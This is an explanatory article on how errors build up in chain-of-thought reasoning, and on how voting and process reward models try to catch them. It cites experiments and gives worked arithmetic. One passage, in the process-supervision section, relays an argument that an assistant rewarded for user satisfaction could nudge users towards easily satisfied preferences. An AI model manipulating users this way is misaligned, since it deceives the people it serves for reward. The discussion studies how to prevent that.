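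Zhang and colleagues' first theorem shows that this term can be very large even for an almost perfect model. For any distance, however small, they construct a case in which the model's answer to every question is within that distance of the truth and the oracle-trajectory risk is zero, yet the final answer is as wrong as the scoring allows. Such cases can be ruled out only if all three of these are stable: the loss (the function that scores errors), the model, and the chain rule (their name for the procedure that forms each new question from the earlier questions and answers). Stable means that a small change in the input changes the output by no more than a fixed multiple of that change.

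Many medical rules are unstable. Suppose a protocol has one regimen for children under 10 kg and another for children of 10 kg or more. A model that calculates a weight of 9.99 kg when the true weight is 10.01 kg has made a tiny error, but it will look up the wrong regimen. Exact marking is an unstable loss for the same reason, since it gives 181.9 the same score as 50 when the right answer is 182.

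If all three are stable, a second theorem limits the mismatch risk to some multiple of the model's largest error on any single question. The multiple depends on the number of steps, K, and on two other numbers. The first, φ, is the most by which the model can magnify a difference between two questions. The second, δ, is the most by which the chain rule can magnify differences in the earlier questions and answers. Unless φ is below 1 and δ above it, the part of the multiple that grows with length is

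1 + φδ + (φδ)² + … + (φδ)^(K−2).

For a chain of 11 steps, this sum is just under 2 if φδ is 0.5, exactly 10 if φδ is 1, and 1,023 if φδ is 2. So errors stay bounded when the product is below 1, grow linearly when it equals 1, and grow exponentially when it is above 1. In the bounded case, each step shrinks the error passed to it, which has the same role as repair in the two-state example. In the excluded case, where φ is below 1 and δ is above 1, errors can grow exponentially even when the product is below 1, because a mistake can pass from question to question through the chain rule and grow each time.

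Zhang and colleagues also prove that no one can tighten the bound without further assumptions, because for every φ and δ some case reaches it. Their results cover only a fixed number of steps and a model that doesn't sample its tokens. They expect randomness to complicate the notation without changing the basic picture, but they have not proved this. A hospital would also struggle to use the bound in practice, because it would need to know the model's largest error on any question, and establishing that would already provide much of the guarantee.

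A chain can also start from a slightly different question, as when two nurses word the same request differently. In *Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study how much such a change affects the answer. They treat each step as a function of the model's previous internal state and the original prompt. One constant, γ, limits how much of a difference in the state carries through a step, and another, C, limits how much the changed prompt adds at each step. If γ is below 1, existing differences shrink, but the changed prompt keeps adding new ones. As the chain grows, the ceiling on the total difference approaches C/(1 − γ) times the size of the original change, or 20% of it when γ is 0.5 and C is 0.1. Wang and colleagues conclude that longer reasoning reduces the effect of a changed prompt but cannot eliminate it.

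Their theorem doesn't prove that any effect remains, because a ceiling above zero only leaves that possible. The algebra also makes the damping doubtful. By the paper's definitions, every chain starts from the same blank state, so the disturbance after the first step is at most C times the change. This is below the long-run ceiling of C/(1 − γ) times the change. In the example, the ceiling rises from 0.1 towards 0.2 as the chain gets longer.

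The better evidence for damping is experimental. Wang and colleagues asked four models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the same questions under many different prompts and measured how much the answers varied, on a scale where 0 means the answer never changed. Answers varied less when the chains had more steps. On competition mathematics, the variation was 0.475 for Llama 2, an old model without reasoning training, and 0.097 for Qwen3 in its reasoning mode. The models that write long chains are also more capable, which could account for some of the difference.

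### Planting errors in the reasoning

One way to study how often models repair their errors is to plant an error and let the model continue. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) did this in *Fragile Thoughts* with 13 models and the school-level word problems of GSM8K. They gave each model a problem and the first few steps of a solution, and asked it to finish. They then repeated the test with one of five changes to the supplied steps, using 100 problems for each kind of change. The table shows the average accuracy of the 13 models.

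| Change to the supplied steps | Accuracy with sound steps (%) | Accuracy with changed steps (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong result for a calculation | 96.4 | 78.4 |
| Right result in different units | 94.8 | 86.2 |
| False equation credited to the problem's author | 96.4 | 93.5 |
| Missing steps | 95.2 | 93.0 |
| Irrelevant additions | 97.8 | 97.4 |

In one problem, the supplied steps gave 42 + 14 as 54 instead of 56. GPT-4o mini halved 54 and answered 27 without mentioning the error. In another, the steps gave 40 − 7 as 89. Gemini 3 Flash called this a typo, used 33 instead and got the right answer.

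The average for wrong calculations combines very different results across models. Ministral 3B fell from 80% to 22%, Gemma 3 4B from 95% to 39%, and GPT-5.2 from 99% to 92%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash did not fall at all. The figures for changed units are harder to interpret, as Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal acknowledge, because many of the problems don't specify the units of the answer.

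A second experiment had a much more favourable result. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) altered the chains of nine open-weight reasoning models with up to 32 billion parameters. They cut each chain off at one of five points, between 10% and 90% of the way through, and made one of seven changes. Some changes were harmless, such as rewording the text so far. Others added noise, such as a paragraph from Wikipedia, or misled the model with a false mathematical fact or a wrong step. Each model then continued its altered chain eight times, and they counted it as robust on a problem if at least five of the eight answers were right. Most models scored close to perfect on most of the changes.

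The researchers also inserted up to five wrong steps into a single chain of reasoning on a logic problem, with a paragraph of the model's own reasoning after each. This is close to a direct test of the compounding argument. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, was right 63.4% of the time after one wrong step. If each wrong step independently did the same damage, the model would be right about 10% of the time after five, but it was right 45.6% of the time. QwQ-32B, one of the strongest models, fell only from 99.8% to 99.1%.

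Expressing doubt seems to help the models recover. In undisturbed reasoning, about 15% of sentences questioned what came before, and the share rose sharply after most of the changes. Rewording, however, removed the hesitations, and the model carried on in the same confident style. The share of doubtful sentences fell to about 8%. Of the seven changes, this apparently harmless one lowered accuracy most consistently. Recovery can also lengthen the reasoning: after a stray paragraph from Wikipedia was inserted, chains were more than three times as long on average.

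The choice of models explains much of the disagreement between the two experiments. In the first, most of the damage occurred in small models without reasoning training, and the strongest models recovered from nearly everything. The type of problem matters too. A GSM8K solution has only three to ten steps, and a model that has to finish one may build on the steps it is given without checking them, whereas a reasoning model usually writes at length and checks its own text. Which model wrote the earlier text seems to matter little. When von Recum and colleagues had QwQ-32B take over disturbed chains from the smallest model, it was robust on 97% of problems. When the smallest model took over from QwQ-32B, it was robust on 67%.

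The second experiment was also easier to pass, because it used only problems that every model had already solved and counted five right answers out of eight as success. Both experiments inserted errors that the model had not made itself, and these may be easier to spot than its own. Whatever led a model to write a wrong step may also lead it to accept that step on a second reading. The measured recovery rates are therefore probably too high to use as the repair rate in the two-state example, especially for problems that are hard for the model.

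### Puzzles that grow longer

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) provides the best-known evidence that long chains fail. In it, researchers at Apple tested reasoning models on four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks the shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves, so five disks need 31 moves and ten need 1,023. The researchers ran each model 25 times at each size and checked every move with a simulator.

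On the smallest puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. Reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles. Beyond a certain size, the accuracy of both fell to zero or close to it. Near that point, the reasoning models began to write less reasoning, although most were far below their output limits. Even with the solution method in the prompt, the models failed at roughly the same size.

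The results fit the compounding argument only loosely. If the error rate per move were constant, the first mistake in the Tower of Hanoi should come after about the same number of moves regardless of the number of disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake after about 100 moves with ten disks, but before the fiftieth move with twelve. It almost always solved the five-disk version, yet it failed at an 11-move puzzle about ferrying three pairs of people across a river. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that examples of the larger river puzzles are rare on the web. That would fit the earlier finding that chain-of-thought reasoning helps most when the steps are familiar.

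Lawsen soon pointed out that the river puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people, so the researchers had marked models wrong for not solving unsolvable puzzles. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) makes the same criticism. The results for six or more pairs are therefore invalid, but the models' failure with three pairs is still a valid result.

Lawsen's objection that the models had no room to write out long solutions is less convincing. By Lawsen's corrected estimate of ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens is enough for at least twelve disks, and most models failed before nine. Lawsen then proposed that models cut solutions short to limit their length, even when they have room to continue, and cited one that did so. This may explain some of the failures, but not wrong moves in the middle of a solution.

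Lawsen asked several models for a short computer program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They did this with very high accuracy, so they evidently knew the method, although Lawsen ran too few trials for firm statistics. Sinha and colleagues likewise interpret the original failures as mistakes in carrying out a plan that the models already had. This would explain why putting the method in the prompt made no difference. A user who needs the list of moves still gets a wrong one, but can avoid the problem by having the model write the program and then running it.

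Later models can carry out much longer plans, but their length is still limited. When Sinha and colleagues asked models to add up a long series of numbers in a single response, Claude 4 Sonnet could handle 432 additions with at least 80% accuracy and GPT-5 could handle 2,176. If GPT-5's errors were independent and never repaired, it would make about one error in 10,000 additions. On the Tower of Hanoi, *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) found that Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek V3.1 still reached only seven or eight disks in a single pass. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Kimi K2 Thinking, and still reports a sharp collapse once the solution becomes too long.

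Splitting up the work affects how errors build up. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports that one system that does this completed a Tower of Hanoi of over a million moves. *LEAD* (2026) tests an extreme form of splitting, in which the model receives only the current position of the puzzle and writes only the next move and the resulting position. Past mistakes can't then influence the model through the text, but the model also has no earlier text to check against. If it records a position wrongly, it starts the next step from that position and can't detect the error.

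Length alone may be less of a problem when every step is simple and of the same kind. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026) gave 16 open-weight models chains of rules such as "if X₀ then X₁, if X₁ then X₂", told them that X₀ holds, and asked whether the last item in the chain is true. On chains of 128 rules, 14 of the 16 models were right at least 95% of the time. If each step were 99% accurate and no errors were corrected, a model would follow only 28% of these chains to the end.

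These scores are weaker evidence than they look, because the right answer was always "True". Islam and colleagues then added a premise that contradicted the chain and counted only "Indeterminate" as correct, although the prompt didn't explain when to use that answer. The best reasoning models scored a little over 70%. The seven models without reasoning training, which all had perfect scores on the 128-rule chains, now scored zero or almost zero, so their results on both tests were nearly the same as those of a program that always answers "True".

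## Can sampling many answers and voting remove the errors?

A model that makes a mistake on one attempt may avoid it on the next. Self-consistency takes advantage of this by having the model answer the same question several times. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced the method, which has three steps:

1. Prompt the model to reason before it answers.
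2. Sample several chains of thought for the same question, instead of always taking the most probable token.
3. Set the reasoning aside, count the final answers and return the most common one.

Suppose a model works out 7 × 26 five times and gets 182, 188, 182, 172 and 182. A majority vote selects 182. Multiplication can go wrong in many ways, which tend to give different numbers, while every correct calculation gives the same one.

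With 40 samples per question, voting raised PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%. Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability the model assigned to the whole solution, adjusted for length. This made almost no difference, because the model assigned about the same probability to right and wrong solutions.

Voting helps reasoning models too. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero scored 77.9% on single attempts and 86.7% with voting over 16 attempts. For GPT-4o, which lacks reasoning training, voting over 64 attempts raised accuracy only from 9.3% to 13.4%. The gain evidently depends on how often the model finds the right answer on a single attempt.

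### Voting on every step

Voting on complete solutions works badly for very long tasks. If each step has a 99% chance of being right, only about one in 23,000 solutions of 1,000 steps will have no errors, so the correct solution might never appear among the samples. MAKER, the system that completed the million-move Tower of Hanoi, votes on each move instead.

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues use each call to the model for a single move. The prompt gives the rules, the previous move, the current position and a fixed procedure. The procedure is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if it did not move last time, and otherwise to make the only legal move that leaves it in place. The model replies with the move and the resulting position. A program collects replies until one answer is k votes ahead of every other, then passes the winning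 position to the next call.

The program also discards any reply that is longer than 750 tokens or breaks the required format, such as by listing a disk twice. Meyerson and colleagues had noticed that such replies often came from confused reasoning. Roughly one in 1,000 short replies was wrong, compared with about one in ten replies of more than about 700 tokens.

To calculate the chance of a correct vote, suppose that each valid reply is right with probability p, that the replies are independent, and that all wrong replies give the same wrong answer. The right answer then wins with probability

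p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k).

This follows from comparing pairs of vote sequences. In any sequence that the right answer wins, it has exactly k more votes than the wrong one. Swapping all the right and wrong votes produces a sequence that the wrong answer wins, and the original is (p/(1 − p))^k times as probable. This ratio is the same for every pair, so it is also the odds that the right answer wins. At p = 0.99 and k = 3, the odds are 99³ to 1, or 970,299 to 1.

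With 20 disks, the puzzle takes 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves, and a run is perfect only if the correct move wins the vote at every step. The table shows the results for p = 0.99.

| Lead required (k) | Chance of a wrong vote at one step | Average votes per step | Chance of a perfect run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1.0 | practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | 2.0 | practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 3.1 | 34% |
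| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 4.1 | 99% |

If the assumptions hold, going from k = 3 to k = 4 takes about a third more calls and almost guarantees success. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so k = 5 would give the same 99% chance over 100 million steps.

Meyerson and colleagues ran the puzzle with k = 3 and gpt-4.1-mini, a small model without reasoning training. At an error rate of one in 1,000, the formula gives a 99.9% chance of a perfect run, and MAKER got every move right. A single success is weak evidence for a figure that high, since even a system that succeeds only 5% of the time could succeed on its first try. The pattern of votes is stronger evidence, because the number of undecided steps fell exponentially after the third round, as the theory predicts.

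### When the wrong answer leads

Under this formula, voting helps only if p is above one half. Suppose that at some step 40% of samples give the right answer and the other 60% all give the same wrong answer. With k = 3, the vote is right 23% of the time, and with k = 10, less than 2%. More votes make the result worse because voting finds the model's most likely answer, whether or not it is correct.

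If one step in 10,000 were like this, the 20-disk puzzle would contain about 105 of them. Around 81 would fail at k = 3, and nearly all would fail with a larger k. These steps would be hard to notice in the model's average accuracy per step, because they would lower it by less than a hundredth of a percentage point.

Meyerson and colleagues' calibration could easily have missed steps that the model consistently gets wrong. They ran the model twice on 10,000 random steps and found none that it got wrong both times. But if one step in 10,000 were bad, a random sample of 10,000 would contain no bad steps 37% of the time. The full run later settled the question for this puzzle, because the correct moves are known and MAKER made all of them, but a new task has no known answers to check against.

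Even the successful run showed signs that errors were concentrated at certain steps. If every step had the same error rate and the votes were independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong at only one or two steps. With looser limits on length and format, both were wrong at many more. Discarding long and malformed replies removed some of these cases. At step 10,241, the right answer won only after 18 votes. The prompt lists the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and in the wrong replies the model mistook disk 14, at the bottom of a peg, for the top disk. It moved disk 13 to that peg, although disk 2 was on top. Meyerson and colleagues found no apparent reason why a few steps were so much harder than the rest.

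Li and Long (2026), in *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*, prove that voting amplifies the leading answer in both directions. If a wrong answer has probability u and the right one a smaller probability v, the chance that b votes return the right answer is at most

(1 − (√u − √v)²)^b.

For the 60–40 split above, the expression in brackets is about 0.98, so the right answer has less than one chance in 25,000 of winning after 500 votes. When the right answer is the more likely one, a similar bound limits the wrong answer's chance of winning.

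Even then, a narrow lead takes many votes to establish. *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (2025) shows that the number needed grows with 1/Δ², where Δ is the gap between the probabilities of the top two answers. Its bound for keeping the chance of error to at most δ is 2 ln(1/δ)/Δ² votes. With two competing answers and δ at 1%, that is about 230 votes for a 60–40 lead and about 23,000 for a 51–49 lead.

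### How often the leading answer is wrong

The answer with the most votes is often wrong on harder problems. Li and Long sampled gpt-4.1-mini, the model that MAKER used, nine times on each problem in MATH-500. A wrong answer got more votes than the right one on 28.4% of the problems. In some of these cases, amounting to 6.6% of all problems, the model had found the right answer at least once. The researchers cut replies off at 1,024 tokens, so unfinished solutions may account for some of the failures.

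Much larger samples don't remove the problem. In *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026), Bay and Yearick analysed up to 10,000 attempts per problem by a small Llama 3 model on a set of GSM8K problems. The model found the right answer at least once for nearly every problem, but voting accuracy levelled off at 87%. A smaller Llama model found the right answer to 88% of MATH-500 problems within 256 attempts, but voting got only 45% right and barely improved after 64 attempts. To use the right answers that lose the vote, a system needs some other way to recognise them, such as a learned scorer or a proof checker.

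Voting reached 45% even though the right answer had more than half the samples on only 20% of problems. On the other problems that voting got right, the right answer won with less than half because the wrong answers were scattered, as Wang and colleagues had expected. Voting can therefore be right even when p is below one half, if there are many different wrong answers.

Repeated attempts at the same question were almost independent. Bay and Yearick compared five sessions with the smaller model and found that a problem's success rate hardly changed from one session to the next. Voting stopped improving accuracy because the model's most likely answer to many problems was wrong, and drawing more independent samples makes that answer more likely to win the vote.

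Voting can raise a model's average accuracy while making a right answer less likely on most questions. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) tested two small models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. Voting over 64 samples raised Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% and Llama-3-8B's from 27.3% to 31.3%. But compared with a single sample, voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Large gains on a minority of questions outweighed these losses. Both models scored not far above the 25% expected from guessing, so voting would probably hurt a strong model on a smaller share of questions.

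Reasoning training has a mixed effect on this problem. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compares each Qwen3 model with reasoning switched on and off. In all ten comparisons, reasoning made two wrong answers to the same problem more likely to match. For the larger model on MATH-500, the chance rose from 30% to 49%. But reasoning also made wrong answers rarer. The share of problems on which fewer than half of eight samples were right fell from an average of 37% to 14%. The two effects roughly cancelled out, and on MATH-500 voting removed about a quarter of the remaining errors with or without reasoning.

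A reasoning model fails less often, but its samples are more likely to agree when it fails, so agreement is a poor guide to whether an answer is right. Althoubi tested seven ways of giving more weight to confident answers, across eight models and five sets of questions, and none reliably beat a plain vote. In Bahuguna's experiment, on the questions where each model's samples agreed most, the most common answer was right only 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama. Llama did better on the questions where its samples agreed least.

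### Votes from different models

If one model keeps making the same mistake, asking other models helps to the extent that they fail on different questions, and they often don't. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports that on one public leaderboard with four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

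Correlation greatly reduces the value of extra votes. A standard formula from survey statistics says that n votes with an average correlation of ρ are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Bay and Yearick cite a study of nine models used as judges, whose errors had an average correlation of about 0.39. The nine were worth only about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more judges with the same correlation could never bring the total above 2.6.

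Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured a stricter limit with 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 MATH-500 problems, or 5.2%, though with only 17 such problems the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3.0% to 8.1%. A vote can only return an answer that some model gave, so no vote among them could have scored more than 94.8% on the 330 problems. Chen also found that a varied group of models did better than repeated samples from a single model of similar quality.

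Adding weaker models can also make the vote worse than the best model alone. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models scored 84.3% on legal questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. When several models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, probably because many questions had one especially plausible wrong option.

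### Known steps and matching answers

MAKER also depends on having a correct procedure. Its prompt contained one for the Tower of Hanoi, so the model only had to carry it out. Voting on each calculation can't correct a wrong plan, such as one based on the wrong handbook entry.

Meyerson and colleagues have begun to address this with a version in which the model also proposes ways to split up the task and votes on them. In preliminary tests with multiplication, it solved every problem with five-digit numbers and 95% of those with six-digit numbers. Multiplication is a favourable case because every sound way of splitting it leads to the same product, which isn't true of deciding how to treat a patient.

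The program must also be able to tell when two answers are the same. Suppose 25% of samples give "0.5", 20% give "1/2" and 30% give "2". A literal count returns 2, although 45% of the samples agree on one half. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) shows how grouping equivalent answers before the count can let a right answer win when it would otherwise lose. Grouping is easy to program for numbers but takes judgement for free text, and *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) warns that unclear equivalence can turn extra votes into "a confident shared error". For example, someone has to decide before the count whether "320 to 400 mg a day" and "about 350 mg" are the same recommendation, and the answer may depend on the patient.

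### A conditional guarantee

Voting therefore provides a conditional guarantee, meaning a bound that holds only if certain assumptions do. Suppose that a task has s correctly specified steps, that a program can match the answers reliably, that samples at each step are independent, and that the right answer has a probability of at least p at every step, where p is above one half. The chance of a perfect run is then at least

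(p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k))^s.

If the assumptions hold, raising k can bring this probability as close to 1 as we like. Independence is realistic for repeated samples from one model, and for some tasks we can specify the steps and the matching rule. It is much harder to show that the right answer is the most likely one at every step. That requirement is essentially the per-query condition in *Token Complexity Theory for AI-Augmented Computing*, and an average accuracy, however high, doesn't establish it.

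Suppose the dose checker usually reads the entry for older infants when the patient is premature. Ten samples would then probably agree on the wrong verdict, and a hospital that took agreement as a sign of safety would be less likely to send the prescription to a pharmacist.

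## What is process supervision, and why reward steps instead of answers?

Voting compares only final answers, so a common wrong answer can beat a correct one reached by sound reasoning. Process supervision gives feedback on each step of the reasoning.

### One solution, two kinds of reward

An outcome reward depends only on the final answer. For a question x and a solution y,

R(x, y) = 1 if the final answer is right, and 0 otherwise.

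A process reward scores one step at a time. If the solution has steps y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on, the reward for step t is

r_t = r(x, y₁ … y_(t−1), y_t),

so it depends on the question, the earlier steps and the step itself. The simplest version gives 1 for a right step and 0 for a wrong one.

Suppose a model works out 7 × 26 like this:

1. 7 × 2 = 14
2. 14 × 10 = 140
3. 7 × 6 = 48
4. 140 + 48 = 182

In fact 7 × 6 is 42, and 140 + 48 is 188. The two errors cancel, so the final answer is right. The outcome reward is 1, the same as for a perfect solution, while the process rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0.

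Another attempt might get the first three steps right and then write 140 + 42 = 192. Its outcome reward is 0 and its process rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0. Training on outcome rewards would make every step of the lucky solution more likely, including its two errors. It would also make every step of this attempt less likely, including the three correct ones. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes this as a weakness of any method that gives the whole solution a single score.

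Outcome rewards have a large advantage because a short program can compare 182 with the known answer. *VeriGate* (2026) notes that such a reward is hard to exploit if the checker is trustworthy. No comparable program can judge steps written in ordinary language, so developers usually get step scores from a process reward model (PRM), a trained model that can be wrong.

### Reasons for scoring the steps

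The most practical reason is that step scores locate the error. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, point out that most attempts at hard problems contain a mistake, so learning that another attempt failed provides little information. If a model fails 95% of the time, the label "wrong" provides about 0.07 bits, where one bit is the information in a fair coin toss. If the first mistake is equally likely to be at any of 20 steps, identifying that step provides another 4.3 bits.

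Step scores also discourage faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from a model trained only on final answers. The problem asks how many face masks a man uses every two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The model correctly found that he uses six masks a day. It then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied by two and gave the right answer, 12.

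Such luck is fairly rare in arithmetic, because a wrong step seldom leads to the right number. The dose checker is much more likely to be right by luck, because it has only two possible verdicts. If it reads the wrong handbook entry for an acceptable dose, it may still report that the dose is acceptable. An outcome reward would then reinforce reading the wrong entry.

The last reason to reward steps is that step scores reward methods people endorse. Lightman and colleagues expect this to produce reasoning that people can follow, and they call process supervision inherently safer because it rewards acceptable reasoning directly. Uesato and colleagues argue that it also reduces the incentive to manipulate users. If developers reward an assistant for its users' overall satisfaction, it can get more reward by nudging them towards preferences that are easy to satisfy. If people instead rate each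 action on its own merits, a nudge gets no credit for the higher ratings that follow it.

Process supervision requires someone who can judge the steps. In computer chip design, an example from Uesato and colleagues, a program can measure the power consumption and area of a finished layout, but judging each design decision takes detailed expertise. Judges might also penalise a good method that they don't recognise. Uesato and colleagues generally recommend outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and process feedback elsewhere.

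### Where step labels come from

A PRM is usually a language model that developers have trained further to output, after each step, a probability that the step is good. Its training data are solutions with a label y_t for each step, 1 for good and 0 for bad. If the PRM gives step t the probability p_t, training minimises the sum over all steps of

−[y_t ln p_t + (1 − y_t) ln(1 − p_t)].

When a PRM gives a step 0.9, the penalty is 0.11 if the step is good and 2.30 if it is bad, so training mainly penalizes confident mistakes. What the PRM learns depends on what the labels mean, and there are two common ways to produce them.

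One way to get step labels is to ask people. Uesato and colleagues showed annotators a problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and asked them to mark the first major mistake. Steps before the mistake counted as correct, and the mistake and everything after it counted as incorrect. After discarding about a fifth of the data, mostly because annotators disagreed too often or the problem was ambiguous, they had labels for 1,560 solutions. Labeling by hand is slow and expensive, and it becomes more difficult as the problems get harder.

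The alternative is to work backwards from the final answer. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, define a good step as one from which a model can still reach the right answer. Their procedure is as follows:

1. Take a solution and cut it off after the step to be labelled.
2. Have a language model, the completer, write N continuations from that point.
3. Compare each final answer with the known one.
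4. Label the step with the share of continuations that are right (the soft label), or with 1 if at least one is right and 0 if none is (the hard label).

The next table applies this to the lucky solution of 7 × 26. The numbers of successful continuations are invented but plausible.

| Step | Human label | Continuations that reach 182 | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 2 = 14 | 1 | 8 of 8 | 1 | 1 |
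| 14 × 10 = 140 | 1 | 8 of 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 × 6 = 48 | 0 | 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 1 |
| 140 + 48 = 182 | 0 | 8 of 8 | 1 | 1 |

All four steps receive positive hard labels, because one continuation corrected the error in 7 × 6 by chance. The step 140 + 48 = 182 receives full marks even with soft labels. It already contains the final answer, so its label is effectively an outcome reward. Automatic labels like these can locate an error, but they don't reliably penalise steps that reach the right answer by luck.

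Wang, Li and colleagues checked 160 steps by hand and found that the hard labels were right 86% of the time with four continuations per step. Accuracy fell with more continuations, which they attribute to wrong steps being labeled correct. The arithmetic supports this. If each continuation has a 10% chance of repairing a wrong step, the step will be labeled correct with probability 1 − 0.9^N, where N is the number of continuations. That is 34% for four continuations and 57% for eight. The 86% figure may also overstate the accuracy of the labels they used for training, which came from eight continuations and a smaller completer.

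Larger completers gave better labels in their tests, but none of those completers had reasoning training. Von Recum and colleagues found that modern reasoning models recover from most planted errors. These models could therefore approve many wrong steps if used as completers.

*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes the two kinds of label as measuring correctness and value. A step can be correct but have little value, such as a true statement that doesn't help solve the problem. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) shows that this difference matters by comparing PRMs trained on continuation labels, on labels from a language model acting as judge, and on human labels. The PRM trained on continuation labels was the best at picking a solution with the right answer from eight candidates,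 and the one trained on human labels was the worst. The order was reversed on a test of finding the first wrong step, even though the human-labelled dataset was the smallest.

Continuation labels train a PRM to predict whether the answer will be right, and choosing among eight candidates tests exactly that. A hospital that wants to know whether the reasoning is sound should therefore not rely on a PRM's record at picking right answers. Cheap labels for soundness are still hard to get. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) calls obtaining reliable step labels without exhaustive human annotation the central challenge for these models.

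### From step scores to a chosen answer

To compare whole solutions, a developer has to turn the step scores into a single number. Suppose a PRM gives the four steps of the lucky solution scores of 0.99, 0.98, 0.10 and 0.30. There are three common rules:

- **Product.** Multiplying the scores gives 0.03. If each score is the probability that the step is right given that the earlier ones are, the product is the probability that every step is right.
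- **Minimum.** The lowest score is 0.10. This treats a solution as only as good as its worst step.
- **Last step.** The final score is 0.30. This makes sense if the PRM's score after each step covers everything up to that point.

Multiplying the step scores favours short solutions. Five steps scored 0.98 each give 0.90, while 20 such steps give 0.67, even though each step is equally doubtful. Taking the minimum gives 0.98 in both cases. The last-step rule is risky with continuation labels, because a PRM that had learned them perfectly would give the final step of the lucky solution a score of 1 for its right answer.

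The choice between the product and the minimum of the step scores may matter little in practice. Lightman and colleagues got 78.2% of problems right with the product and 77.6% with the minimum. But Liu and colleagues cite work in which the best rule depended on how the PRM was built.

In best-of-n selection, the generator (the model that writes the solutions) produces n solutions, the PRM scores each one, and the system returns the one with the highest score. Suppose five attempts at 7 × 26 give 188 three times, with scores of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, and 182 twice, with scores of 0.9 and 0.7. A vote returns 188, but best-of-5 returns 182, the correct answer. A good PRM can therefore select a correct answer that would lose the vote. Some systems combine the two methods by adding up the scores for each answer, which here gives 1.6 for 182 and 0.4 for 188.

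Wang, Li and colleagues used their PRM with the minimum rule to choose among 256 solutions to each problem. They compared it with voting and with an outcome reward model (ORM), which is trained to predict from a whole solution whether its final answer is right, for use when the right answer isn't known. When a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model generated the solutions, the PRM picked a correct one for 44.5% of MATH-500 problems, compared with 40.4% for the ORM and 39.4% for voting. With a DeepSeek model the results were closer, at 47.0% for the PRM, 45.3% for the ORM and 45.4% for voting. On the easier GSM8K problems, the PRM beat the ORM by about one percentage point.

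The PRM also has to be good enough for the generator. When Wang, Li and colleagues had a small reward model choose among a large model's solutions, it did worse than a plain vote. With small reward models, accuracy tended to fall as the number of candidates grew.

This is partly because a larger pool contains more solutions that could mislead the scorer. Lightman and colleagues show several that misled theirs. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball of each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob moves a random ball back, and the question is how likely the bags are to end up with the same contents. The solution counted five favourable outcomes out of 30 and answered 1/6, and the PRM did not catch the error. The right answer is 1/3, because Bob has two balls of the matching colour to choose from, which the solution overlooked.

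Suppose a scorer gives a top score to one in 1,000 wrong solutions. If almost every attempt at a problem is wrong, a pool of 1,860 attempts has about an 84% chance of containing at least one wrong solution with a top score. So a scorer that rarely makes this mistake on a single solution can still often select a wrong answer from a large pool.

### Similar answers, different reasoning

Uesato and colleagues made the first thorough comparison of process and outcome feedback for language models, using GSM8K and a model with 70 billion parameters. They measured final-answer error, the share of problems with a wrong answer, and trace error, the share of correct answers whose reasoning contains at least one wrong step. They estimated trace error from human ratings of 200 correctly answered problems for each model.

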